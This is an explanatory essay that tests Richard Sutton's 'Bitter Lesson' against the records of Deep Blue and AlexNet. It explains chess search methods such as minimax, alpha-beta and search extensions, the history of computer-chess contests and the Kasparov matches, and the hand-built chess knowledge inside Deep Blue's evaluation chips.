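# Deep Blue, AlexNet and the claim that scale beats domain-specific engineering

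## The claim that scale beats built-in knowledge, and the two cases behind it

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in a six-game match. It chose its moves mainly by search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's as two.

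AlexNet is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto to name the objects in photographs, and in 2012 they entered a version in the yearly ImageNet contest for that task. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017, a reprint of their original paper with a new prologue), they reported an error rate of 15.3% for their entry and 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on image measurements that people had designed by hand.

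Writers on artificial intelligence often cite Deep Blue and AlexNet together as evidence that the field advances by using more computation and data rather than by building more human knowledge into programs. The best-known statement of that view comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from rewards.

### What Sutton claimed

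In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". General methods work across many fields and improve with more computation. Sutton named two, search and learning. Other methods depend on domain knowledge, which is human understanding of one field, such as chess or images, that designers write into a system.

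His explanation starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. The computers available to a research project stay roughly the same over the few years it lasts, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add more human knowledge. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available. If the price halves every two years, for instance, the same money buys 32 times as much after ten. A method that can use the extra computation then moves ahead of one that cannot.

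Sutton allowed that researchers could in principle build in human knowledge and exploit extra computation at once, but he thought the two compete in practice. Time spent on one is not spent on the other, and people grow attached to the approach they have invested in. He also argued that human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to use extra computation.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton wrote that the chess methods that beat Kasparov relied on "massive, deep search", while most computer-chess researchers had been pursuing methods that used human understanding of the game. He wrote that older vision methods looked for edges or other properties people had chosen, while modern neural networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small filter at every place in an image. Invariance means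 that certain changes to the image should not change the answer. For example, a cat should still be recognized as a cat when it moves to the left of the frame.

Deep Blue is an example of one general method, search, and AlexNet is an example of another, learning. Sutton noted that learning played no big role in the 1997 Deep Blue program. He also discussed the board game Go, where he saw the pattern from chess repeat 20 years later, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

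Two years before Sutton's essay, Krizhevsky and his co-authors made a narrower version of the argument in their prologue. They wrote that "learning beats programming" given enough computation and data, but only for complicated tasks in which a system must combine many noisy cues. Recognising a dog in a photograph is such a task. Chess, with exact rules and a board that both players see in full, is not obviously one, and their statement does not cover search.

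### Five parts of the claim

Sutton's argument contains several assertions, and a person could accept some of them and reject others. It is easier to test when split up:

- (a) A general method keeps improving as it gets more computation or data.
- (b) Built-in domain knowledge helps at first, and then the gains from it level off.
- (c) Built-in knowledge also gets in the way of methods that scale.
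- (d) General methods therefore overtake systems that depend on built-in knowledge.
- (e) The same will happen in other fields.

Part (a) is a claim about a curve that anyone can check over the range researchers have measured. Sutton went further and wrote that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily", which no finite set of measurements can establish. Krizhevsky and colleagues made a more modest claim in their original paper, writing that their experiments suggested results would improve if they simply waited for faster chips and bigger datasets. Later results could test that forecast.

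Parts (b) and (c) look alike but need different evidence. Gains from chess knowledge could level off without the knowledge harming search, whereas (c) holds only if it does harm search. In chess, an obvious candidate for that harm is lost time, since a program that spends twice as long judging each position can judge only half as many in the same time. Sutton also described a separate harm to researchers, who spent years on the wrong approach and became loyal to it, but no experiment on a program could detect that.

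The difficulty with (d) is that Sutton's claim concerns the long run, and he did not say how long that is. Neither a knowledge-heavy system's lead after five years nor its loss in a single contest shows whether he is right. The useful comparison follows knowledge-heavy systems and systems that rely on scale over a period in which computation grew a great deal.

Part (e) is a prediction, and Sutton has since been cautious about it. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it need not apply to the next 70 years. He was also unsure whether large language models are an instance of it. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they get their abilities from text that people wrote, which he counted as a way of building in human knowledge. Other critics accept the history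 but dispute the popular reading of it. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, argues that scale is necessary for progress but not sufficient.

### Search and knowledge in a chess program

Chess players and programmers measure the depth of a search in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so searching one ply ahead means examining 35 positions, two plies about 1,200, four plies 1.5 million and six plies 1.8 billion. At 200 million positions a second, a complete six-ply search would take about nine seconds and a complete eight-ply search about three hours. Chess programs search deeper than this because they skip lines of play that cannot affect the final choice.

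Almost no search reaches the end of the game, so the program uses an evaluation function to score the positions where it stops. The simplest kind counts pieces, with one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. The program then works backwards from those scores, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply worst for the program and that the program always picks its own best option. It plays the move that ends up with the highest score.

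Most of a chess program's domain knowledge is in the evaluation function. A programmer can add terms for king safety, say, or for pawns that no enemy pawn can stop. Each term is a feature, a property that the program detects and weights. Search and knowledge can partly replace each other. A program without a rule about unsafe kings may still find the danger if it searches far enough ahead to reach the checkmate.

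### Learning and knowledge in an image recogniser

In image recognition, features are properties of a picture, such as an edge at a certain angle, and a classifier uses them to pick a category. In older systems, people designed the features by hand. One widely used handcrafted set, SIFT, describes small patches of an image by the directions in which brightness changes. Training adjusted only the classifier, which learned which combinations of handcrafted features go with which category.

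Training adjusts a system's numbers, called parameters, using examples with known answers. AlexNet took an image as raw colour values and produced a probability for each category. An algorithm called backpropagation then computed how the result depended on each parameter, and the training program changed each one slightly to make the correct label more probable. Krizhevsky and colleagues repeated this for roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million labelled images. This process set both the feature detectors and the classifier, so AlexNet learned its features.

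AlexNet, however, had assumptions about images built in before training began. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small learned filters at every place in an image. This design assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in another, and that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Researchers call such built-in restrictions on a learning system inductive biases. Krizhevsky and colleagues described these assumptions as "strong and mostly correct". They argued that a model needs a good deal of prior knowledge because even ImageNet is too small to specify the whole problem.

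AlexNet fits Sutton's claim less well if convolution counts as domain knowledge. Convolution builds in knowledge about images, but that knowledge is very general and includes nothing about what a dog looks like. People also supplied the labels, but under the definition above those count as data, because nobody wrote them into the design.

### Three things that "scale" can mean

Scale is the amount of computation or data a method uses, or the size of its model. The three can grow separately, and the two cases differ in which of them mattered.

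Deep Blue's scale was in computation during play, where more speed let it examine more positions before each move. AlexNet did most of its computation before the contest, in training, which took five to six days for one network on two GPUs, chips made for 3D graphics that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. AlexNet was also large in data and model size, with 1.2 million training images and 60 million parameters. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2025) credits AlexNet with first bringing together deep neural networks, big datasets and GPU computing, and adds that each needed the others.

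The ImageNet contest followed the model of an older one, PASCAL VOC, but used data on a new scale. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the 2010 contest increased the data from 19,737 images in 20 categories to 1,461,406 images in 1,000. Making a chess program search faster and giving an image network more photographs are both tests of "scale", but they test different things, so a result from one does not automatically carry over to the other.

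### How to measure a win

The ImageNet organisers withheld the correct labels of the test images, and each team submitted its program's guesses. Each image had only one official label, even if it showed several things, such as a dog on a sofa. The standard measure therefore allows five guesses: top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. Five random guesses among 1,000 categories would give an error of 99.5%. Top-1 error, which allows a single guess, is always at least as high. On the 2010 test images, Krizhevsky and colleagues measured 37.5% top-1 and 17.0% top-5 error for the same network.

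Chess uses the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score. A win counts as one point, a draw as half and a loss as zero. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players have a rating gap *d* of 0 and an expected score of 0.5. For an expected score of 0.75, 10^(−d/400) must equal 1/3, so *d* is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 3, or about 190 points. A program that scores 75% against its earlier version, over enough games to rule out luck, is therefore about 190 Elo points stronger.

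The formula lets researchers compare different kinds of changes on one scale, such as a 60-point gain from doubling a program's speed and a 20-point gain from a new evaluation term (invented figures). Elo and top-5 error cannot be converted into each other. Error cannot fall below zero, so gains in percentage points must eventually shrink however good the method is, while Elo has no fixed ceiling. "Levels off" therefore means something slightly different in each field.

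### Which evidence bears on which part

Contest records establish who won, when and by how much, which helps show whether general methods overtook the others (d). But they compare whole systems, so they cannot separate the effect of computation from that of design. Design documents can show how much domain knowledge the winners contained. The most direct tests of (a), (b) and (c) are controlled experiments, in which researchers deepen a program's search without changing its evaluation function, or remove or change one part of a system to measure what it contributes (an ablation). Running old programs on new hardware, and new programs on old hardware, helps separate the effects of hardware and methods. For the long run, later systems can show whether designers dropped the built-in knowledge, kept it or brought it back. Publication records and researchers' own accounts are evidence on the human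 side of (c), whether attachment to built-in knowledge delayed anyone. Testing the prediction about other fields (e) requires cases from outside chess and image recognition.

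## The contest record in chess, from Shannon to the 1997 match

Chess programs have met in regular tournaments since 1970. Nearly all the successful ones followed a scheme that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set out before anyone had a working chess program. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that the opening position leads to about 10^120 possible games. A machine that worked through one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, so he proposed stopping the search early, scoring the positions reached and working backwards from those scores to choose a move.

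### Minimax and alpha-beta on a small tree

Programmers call this method of working backwards minimax because the program seeks the maximum score and its opponent seeks the minimum. The tree below, adapted from Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991), is three plies deep, so the program moves, the opponent replies, and the program moves again. Higher scores are better for the program.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Scores after the program's two possible next moves |
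|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5, 4 |
| A | A2 | 6, 1 |
| B | B1 | 9, 7 |
| B | B2 | 3, 2 |

The calculation starts at the right. After A1 the program would choose the 5, and after A2 the 6. The opponent wants a low score and would reply A1, so move A is worth 5. After B1 the program would get 9 and after B2 only 3, so the opponent would reply B2 and move B is worth 3. The program therefore plays A. The highest score in the table is the 9 under move B, but the opponent would prevent it by replying B2.

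The alpha-beta algorithm reaches the same answer as minimax without examining all eight scores. Suppose it has worked out that A1 is worth 5 and then finds the 6 under A2. The program can now get at least 6 after A2, so the opponent will not choose A2, because A1 holds the program to 5. The algorithm can therefore skip the remaining score under A2.

Next the algorithm turns to move B and happens to try B2 first. Both scores there are low, so the opponent can hold B to 3, which is worse than the 5 that A guarantees. The algorithm drops B without looking at B1, having examined five of the eight scores. The name alpha-beta comes from the two numbers it keeps, alpha for the score the program can already guarantee and beta for the score the opponent can already hold it to.

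The order matters a great deal. Had the algorithm tried B1 first, it would have found the 9 and the 7, learned nothing that ruled out B, and gone on to B2, examining seven scores in all. With the best move first at every point, a tree with *W* moves per position and a depth of *D* plies needs only

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

end positions, where the brackets round *D*/2 up and down. For the small tree that is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. For chess, with 35 moves per position and four plies, it is 1,225 + 1,225 − 1 = 2,449, against 1,500,625 for plain minimax. At eight plies the figures are about 3 million and 2.25 trillion. The three hours that Deep Blue would need for a complete eight-ply search shrink to about 15 milliseconds.

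No program orders its moves perfectly, since a program that could do so would not need to search. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that alpha-beta lets a program search about twice as deep as minimax when the move order is nearly the best, and saves nothing when the order is the worst.

Programmers therefore work hard to guess which move to try first. They try captures early, because a capture often punishes a bad move. They also search one ply, then two, then three, and use each search to order the moves for the next. Marsland reports that the early experimenters were surprised to find this often took less time than searching straight to the full depth.

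Alpha-beta uses no chess knowledge and works for any game of this form. Trying captures first does use chess knowledge, but it speeds up the search without changing how the program evaluates positions. This is a small counterexample to part (c) of Sutton's claim, that built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that scale.

### Quiescence search

A search that stops at a fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange. In Shannon's example, a trade of queens, White takes Black's queen on the last ply, and a piece count puts White a queen ahead even though Black is about to take a queen back. Shannon concluded that a program should apply its evaluation function only to quiet positions.

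Quiescence search is the usual remedy. At the depth limit, the side to move may accept the current score or make a capture. If it captures, the other side gets the same choice, and so on until one side runs out of captures or prefers to stop. More elaborate versions also consider checks. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four more plies can multiply it by up to a thousand.

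It does not solve every problem at the depth limit. Marsland gives an example in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by pushing pawns in the way. After four pawns and eight plies, the loss lies beyond the depth limit, which researchers call the horizon. The search then scores the line as though Black had saved the queen by giving up four pawns. A program can lose material needlessly in this way even though it has calculated every variation correctly to its limit.

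### Every move, or only the plausible ones

Shannon distinguished two ways to use limited computation. A type A program searches every move to a fixed depth. He expected it to play slowly and badly. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at an optimistic one microsecond per position. A type B program searches only moves that look worthwhile and follows forcing lines, such as checks and captures, until the position is quiet.

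Type B is much closer to what people do. Shannon cited experiments by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess masters to analyse positions aloud. In one, the master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in total. Shannon thought a type B program could play "a fairly strong game" at about human speed.

Shannon also saw that a type B program's rule for selecting moves must not discard moves that only look bad, such as one that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it, because some of them are very strong. Alpha-beta avoids this problem because it skips a move only after proving that the move cannot change the result. A type B program risks an error each time it discards a move, and an error near the start of a line removes every later position in that line from the search. In 1991 Marsland concluded that programmers should generally avoid such methods.

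Early computers were so slow that chess programs had little choice but to search selectively (type B). UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a type A program at Los Alamos that took 12 minutes to search four plies on a six-by-six board. A type B program on an IBM 704 searched four plies of full chess in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, type B was the more popular strategy until the 1970s, when faster machines and more efficient search made type A programs stronger.

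This is close to the sequence in Sutton's essay. Programs that used chess knowledge to choose which moves to search were ahead while computation was scarce, and programs that searched every move were ahead once it was plentiful. But both kinds had evaluation functions full of chess knowledge, and only its use in deciding which moves to ignore declined.

### Programs that tried to reason like players

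Some researchers went further than Shannon's type B and tried to program the way strong players think. The best known was Mikhail Botvinnik, a Soviet electrical engineer and former world champion, who started work on a program called Pioneer in 1970. Reznitsky and Chudakoff reported in 1990 that the program followed masters' techniques for scoring positions, ordering moves and cutting off lines. It grouped pieces into chains, along with the paths they would take toward a goal.

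Botvinnik's chess program Pioneer had no contest record. In an online discussion, Vardi dismissed the approach, and another participant quoted a Carnegie Mellon University reviewer who complained that Botvinnik's latest book on the program did not contain a single game it had played. Botvinnik had once listed 60 positions that such a program should solve, and the book gave worked solutions to two of them and to one other position.

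The discussion also quotes Botvinnik's own account. The program ran to about 60,000 lines of Fortran and contained many errors, and the mathematicians who wrote it did not play chess. His team got 16 hours of computer time a week, and a single tree of variations could take six or seven. Nobody got Pioneer to play, so it never lost to a fast-searching program and gives only limited evidence against human-like chess programs. It does show how much work the approach needed before it could produce a single game.

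*Using Plans in Chess* (Wilkins, 1979) describes PARADISE, a program with a large set of rules that recognised patterns and suggested plans. It searched only tens of positions to check the plans, and it found combinations as deep as 19 plies. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, it solved most of 92 test positions from a book of tactical puzzles, averaging about three and a half minutes each. But it could not play a reasonable complete game, because it had no rules for quiet positions or for much of the endgame.

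Hans Berliner, a strong player at Carnegie Mellon, built a tactical analyser called CAPS in the same period. In the 1980s he worked on Hitech, a special-purpose machine designed to search quickly.

Shannon had anticipated the difficulty. He described an alternative to both of his strategies, a program that would recognise standard situations as masters do, and believed it would be much more efficient. But he noted that chess books are written for people, who can grasp a general principle from one or two examples, whereas a computer would need an exact description of each situation and all its exceptions. PARADISE had such descriptions for sharp tactical positions and little else. A fast search program with a crude evaluation function could at least be used in any position.

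### From Chess 4.5 to Deep Thought

Hsu credits Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s by David Slate and Larry Atkin, with first showing that an engineering approach based on hardware speed might work better than imitating human thought. He called all later chess machines clones of it "in one way or another". The world computer championships, as Marsland records them, went as follows:

| Year | Result |
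|---|---|
| 1974 | Kaissa, from Moscow, won all its games |
| 1977 | Chess 4.6 won, running on a Cyber 176 mainframe |
| 1980 | Belle tied with Chaos and won the playoff |
| 1983 | Cray Blitz won, running on a Cray supercomputer |
| 1986 | Four programs tied, among them Cray Blitz and Hitech |
| 1989 | Deep Thought won |

Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine with circuits built for chess, searched about 160,000 positions a second and in 1983 became the first program to earn a US master rating. Deep Thought, which Hsu began with fellow students at Carnegie Mellon, put a chess machine of Belle's type on chips and reached about 700,000 positions a second. One of Hsu's original aims was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle were a thousand times faster. Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, described the strongest programs of the day as "intensive applications of technology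 and known techniques" in the preface to a book about them (Thompson 1990).

The 1980 playoff bears most directly on the dispute over selective search. It matched Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, against Belle, which searched every move with specialised hardware. Belle won convincingly. Marsland called the result perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge.

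The result is still weak evidence, because Chaos had scored as many points as Belle in the tournament itself and had beaten the favourite, Chess 4.0, six years earlier. The two programs also differed in much more than how they selected moves, since different people had written and tested them on different machines. The history of Cray Blitz is more informative, because the same team tried both approaches. Blitz had originally been selective, but the time saved was often not worth the risk of discarding a good move. Once the team had a fast Cray, it switched to searching every move and kept much of the chess knowledge that was slow to compute.

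Faster programs did not always win. In 1986 the microcomputer program Rebel would have won the world title if it had converted its advantage in the last round. Six months after winning the 1989 championship, Deep Thought lost a game to Mephisto, one of a line of commercial European programs, and had to share first place with Hitech in the North American tournament.

David Levy, an International Master, spent years challenging programmers to beat him. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz 4–0, although Hsu considered the two comparable in strength. Levy steered the games into positions he knew computers played badly. Hsu attributed the result to serious gaps in the program's chess knowledge, which a person could find and exploit and which the program could not repair during a match. In December 1989 Levy lost 4–0 to Deep Thought.

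Saying that a program "beat a grandmaster" means little without the time limit, because people make more simple mistakes when hurried. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes per player. Beating one at normal tournament speed took another 11 years. Hsu describes a match in which Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4.5–1.5 to a PC program in fast games but beat it 1.5–0.5 in slower ones.

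### The matches with Kasparov

Kasparov played Deep Thought in 1989 and won both games easily. IBM had by then hired the core of the Deep Thought team, who spent the next several years building Deep Blue. The first version met Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It had 216 chess chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. It won the opening game, the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov won one of the next three games and drew the other two, which left the score level. He then won the last two games, having worked out the machine's weaknesses, and took the match 4–2.

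The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Hsu reports that the new machine had 480 chips, with a combined peak speed about five times the 200 million positions a second it sustained. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, reported 512 chips, but Hsu designed the chips.

Kasparov won the first game. In the second he defended passively and resigned. Analysts on the internet soon found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of inescapable checks. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov made a known opening mistake on move 7 and resigned after move 19, so Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5.

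Deep Blue normally spent about three minutes on a move, but in the second game it spent about 15 on the one that most impressed Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the program first preferred a move that won material, then found during the longer search that Kasparov would get good compensation. It switched to a quieter bishop move that kept the gains. Kasparov thought only the best players in the world could find that move. Deep Blue missed the perpetual check at the end because it lay slightly beyond the depth the program reached, and Kasparov missed it too.

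Between 1996 and 1997, Deep Blue's speed roughly doubled. IBM also redesigned the chip to hold more chess knowledge and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full-time on testing and improving that knowledge. Any of these changes could have won Deep Blue the 1997 match. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the biggest gains were in the evaluation function. Hsu similarly concluded from the 1996 loss that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice", and he put chess knowledge ahead of speed when designing the new chip. These are informed opinions, but none of them could rerun the match with only one of the changes.

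Kasparov's own choices also affected the result. He expected the machine to play much like commercial programs and chose unfamiliar openings to throw it off. Schaeffer and Plaat judged that he had played the better chess but failed to use his chances.

### How little six games establish

Deep Blue's 1997 score of 3.5 out of 6 is 58%, which corresponds to a lead of about 59 Elo points, but six games are too few to show conclusively that it was the stronger player. If the two sides were equal and each game had a 50% chance of being a draw, a given side would still score 3.5 or more in about 39% of six-game matches. Even a player 100 points weaker would do so about 10% of the time. Kasparov's 4–2 win in 1996 is not conclusive either, since a player facing an equal opponent would do at least that well in 19% of matches.

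At the 1997 scoring rate, Deep Blue would have needed about 70 games for its lead to exceed two standard errors, a common rough threshold for ruling out luck. This calculation treats the games as independent, which is generous given that Kasparov later said the second game had left a scar and broken his concentration in the games that followed.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the point when machines overtook people to 2006 rather than 1997. In 2006, the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list gave the program Rybka a rating of 2902, while Kasparov, the highest-rated human, stood at 2851. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so that date is approximate too. But it rests on far more games than the New York match, and the best programs kept improving. By July 2020 the top one was rated 3558. This later record is stronger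 evidence than Deep Blue's win for part (d) of Sutton's claim, that general methods overtake the alternatives in the long run.

Kasparov challenged IBM to a ten-game rematch, to be played that autumn. It never took place, so the six games in New York are the 1997 machine's entire record under tournament conditions.

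## What Deep Blue's designers put into the machine

People still often describe Deep Blue as brute force. In Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, a teacher preparing a class on Sutton's essay wrote that brute-force search on specialized hardware had beaten knowledge-based approaches to chess. Murray Campbell, who did much of the work on Deep Blue's evaluation function, started to use the phrase himself in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), but added "not that we're strictly brute force".

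A chess program can use brute force in its search, by examining every move, or in its evaluation of positions, by relying on speed rather than chess knowledge. Deep Blue used brute force only partly in its search and hardly at all in its evaluation. The fullest account of its design is *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001).

### Eight thousand patterns and their weights

Deep Blue's score for a position was essentially the sum of positive and negative values for the patterns its chips found on the board. The chips could recognise about 8,000 patterns. The simplest were single pieces on particular squares. Others covered trapped knights, pairs of bishops, pawns advancing on the enemy king and pieces the opponent could capture safely.

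The figure of 8,000 features overstates the number of separate ideas, because it counts every combination of circumstances. Campbell and colleagues sorted the features into 38 groups, and 1,024 entries were only a table of values for each type of piece on each square, which most chess programs have.

Before each search, a separate program set the values to suit the position on the board. During the search, the chips scaled some of them according to how many pieces were left. King safety counted fully while most pieces remained and for almost nothing in the endgame, so Deep Blue tended to trade pieces when its own king was less safe than its opponent's. Because the program ran only once per search, some values were out of date when the search looked past an exchange of queens.

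The chip's evaluation of king safety was especially elaborate before castling, the move that shifts the king toward one side of the board. Hsu describes three scores, for castling kingside, castling queenside and staying in the centre. The chip weighted them by how easy castling would be and how safe each destination looked.

Deep Blue's designers chose most of the features and set most of the weights by hand, adjusting a few weights with automatic tools. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that they came up with the first values off the top of their heads, based on experience with Deep Thought. They then watched the machine play, changed values, and reran a large set of test positions to check that nothing had broken.

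Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster IBM hired, came in daily to look for weaknesses. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu said Benjamin played "take-back" chess, retracting his own moves until he found a way to expose a mistake. Benjamin also sent notes about odd moves that the machine had considered but not played. The team had to work out whether the search or the evaluation was at fault, or whether the move was good after all. Campbell said this took the vast majority of his time.

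### The table for rooks on files

Campbell and colleagues printed one part of the evaluation function in detail, the part that scores rooks on files. A file is a column of the board, and a rook is worth more on a file with no pawns in its way. The chip went through the board file by file and, for each side, asked five questions:

| Question about the file | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is there an enemy pawn on it? | 2 |
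| How well do enemy pieces or pawns block the rook or guard that pawn? | 4 |
| Is there a pawn of the rook's own side on it? | 2 |
| How many rooks are not stuck behind their own pawns? | 3 (none, one or two) |
| How close is the file to the centre? | 4 |

Multiplying the numbers of possible answers gives 192 combinations for each side, or 384 in all, nearly 5% of the evaluation function's table entries. Each entry held a base value and two multipliers for king safety, one for when the kings had castled on the same side and one for when they had castled on opposite sides.

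Suppose White has castled on the king's side and Black on the queen's side, and White has a rook on a central file next to Black's king. The file has no pawns, and the rook can safely reach Black's end of the board. Let the base value for this combination be 20 points (an invented figure; chess programs usually count a pawn as 100) and the multiplier 1.5. The rook adds 20 points to the score directly. Another 30 points (20 × 1.5) go into the king-safety calculation, where their effect fades as pieces come off the board.

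A rook behind its own pawn normally gets no credit for the file. An extra rule applied when the pawn could move out of the way by capturing an enemy pawn on a neighbouring file. The chip then treated the pawn as half transparent and gave the rook about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues wrote that this rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

Beginners learn to put rooks on open files, but the opponent can then put rooks there too and trade them. Benjamin pointed out that it can be better to line up the rooks behind a pawn and choose when to open the file. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that the team had not seen this idea discussed much in chess books, and that he built a bonus for it into the new chip.

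In the second game, Deep Blue put its rooks on the a-file behind a pawn that could capture on the b-file. Kasparov had to defend against the file opening at any moment, which Hsu thought wore him down psychologically. The Independent's chess column credited the machine with working out the plan of doubling its rooks, which human players already knew. According to the designers, a grandmaster had supplied the idea before the match.

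No one has reported replaying the game with the rook rule switched off, so we have only the designers' judgment that the rule mattered. Campbell said in his Computer History Museum interview that, given enough time, later programs could find practically every move Deep Blue had played. That might mean deeper search can replace the rule, but those programs' evaluation functions had also improved since 1997.

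### How special hardware made the knowledge affordable

Adding knowledge to an ordinary chess program slows its search. The team had this problem with Deep Thought 2, the machine they built between Deep Thought and Deep Blue. Its hardware could not recognise endings in which each player has one bishop and the two move on squares of opposite colours. Such endings are often drawn even when one side is ahead. The team added a rule for them in software, which slowed the whole system and caused errors where the software and hardware searches met. They kept the rule because they thought the knowledge was worth these drawbacks.

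Deep Blue's chip removed most of this trade-off by checking many patterns at once. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. By that estimate, a processor running 200 million instructions a second could handle as few as 5,000 positions a second, while one chess chip handled 2 to 2.5 million.

The chip also saved time by evaluating positions in two stages. The fast evaluation took one clock cycle and added up the largest and simplest terms. The slow evaluation took 11 cycles and covered pins, king safety, pawn structure and other subtler matters. The chip usually skipped the slow evaluation if the fast score was already so good or bad that the remaining terms could not change the decision. At realistic search depths, only about 15% of positions needed the slow evaluation. Even so, it took up almost half the core of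 the chip, and the evaluation function as a whole used more logic gates than the move generator (66,000 against 52,400, not counting memory).

Hsu's first priority was to fit as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible on the chip. In the slides for his talk *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he wrote "Chip speed is secondary" and listed as goals every evaluation term found in chess books and a new term for every known weakness of computers. He later estimated that a newer manufacturing process and a redesign would allow about 30 million positions a second per chip, more than ten times the speed of the one he built.

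Hsu could put speed second on the chip because the IBM computer could hold a great many chips. Deep Blue had 480, and Hsu noted that a bigger and more expensive system could have been over a hundred times faster. The priority concerned how to use the space on each chip and the designers' time. Hsu still considered speed important, and the same slides describe search speed as an apparent necessary condition for beating Kasparov.

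Because the knowledge was built into hardware, the team could not add a pattern to a finished chip. They could change the weights, and did so between games in 1997, but they had to imitate any missing pattern with ones they already had. Hsu had left a connection for extra circuits that could recognise new patterns, but the team ran out of time to use it.

### Buying extra depth with credit

Deep Blue divided each search among three layers of hardware. In a 12-ply search, one of its 30 general-purpose processors searched the first four plies, all 30 searched the next four, and the chess chips searched the last four and ran the quiescence search. The general-purpose processors examined less than 1% of the positions but covered two thirds of the depth. The team could therefore make the software search on these processors complicated without slowing the machine much.

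They used that freedom to search some lines much deeper than others. Campbell and colleagues trace this choice to a correspondence game that Deep Thought lost to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead than the machine. Strong players can calculate a forcing line, such as a series of checks, beyond the depth that any machine could reach by searching every line equally. The designers wanted Deep Blue to do the same while still searching all moves to a reasonable minimum depth, which would guard against simple mistakes. In a three-minute search, that minimum averaged about 12 plies.

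A check with only one good reply is an example of a forcing move and a forced answer. Extending the search every time such a pair appeared would have made it run practically forever. The team's solution was a system of credit:

1. When a move was much better than its alternatives, the side that played it earned credit, counted in quarters of a ply. The fewer good alternatives there were, the more credit it earned.
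2. Credit built up along a line of play. When one side had more than two plies' worth, the program spent the excess, rounded up to a whole number of plies, on searching that line deeper.
3. The other side then gave up the same amount of credit, though never going below zero.

Suppose each of White's forced moves in a line adds 0.75 of a ply to White's credit. After two such moves the credit is 1.5, which is too little to extend the search. A third brings it to 2.25, so the program searches one ply deeper and White's credit drops to 1.25. A long series of checks therefore keeps extending the search, but a single check doesn't extend it. Each player has a separate credit because both can make forced moves in the same line, and a shared total would grow too quickly.

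The program decided in several ways whether a move deserved credit. It compared the move with its alternatives in shallower searches. It also tested for threats by letting one side pass. If that side then lost quickly, its opponent must have been threatening something. The only legal move in a position could earn two full plies, since there were no alternatives to check. These rules would work in many other games, but others were specific to chess, such as credit for the reply to an advancing passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that he saw no clear line between search and knowledge, because deciding where to look more deeply also takes knowledge.

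The designers tested the method on a position from the second game in 1997, just before Deep Blue's 37th move, using a smaller version of the machine:

| Nominal depth (plies) | Deepest line in software | Estimated deepest line, chips included |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 11–21 |
| 9 | 15 | 21–31 |
| 12 | 23 | 29–39 |

The team could not measure the values in the last column directly, so they estimated them from simulations of the chip. A 12-ply search of a quiet-looking position from the fifth game still reached an estimated 30 to 40 plies on some lines. People quote both 12 and 40 plies for Deep Blue, and both figures describe this same search.

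Campbell and colleagues estimated that the extra searching typically reduced the ordinary search depth by two plies. Under the formula for perfectly ordered alpha-beta search, searching two plies deeper requires examining about 35 times as many positions. By that rough estimate, well over nine tenths of Deep Blue's computation went into searching selected lines more deeply.

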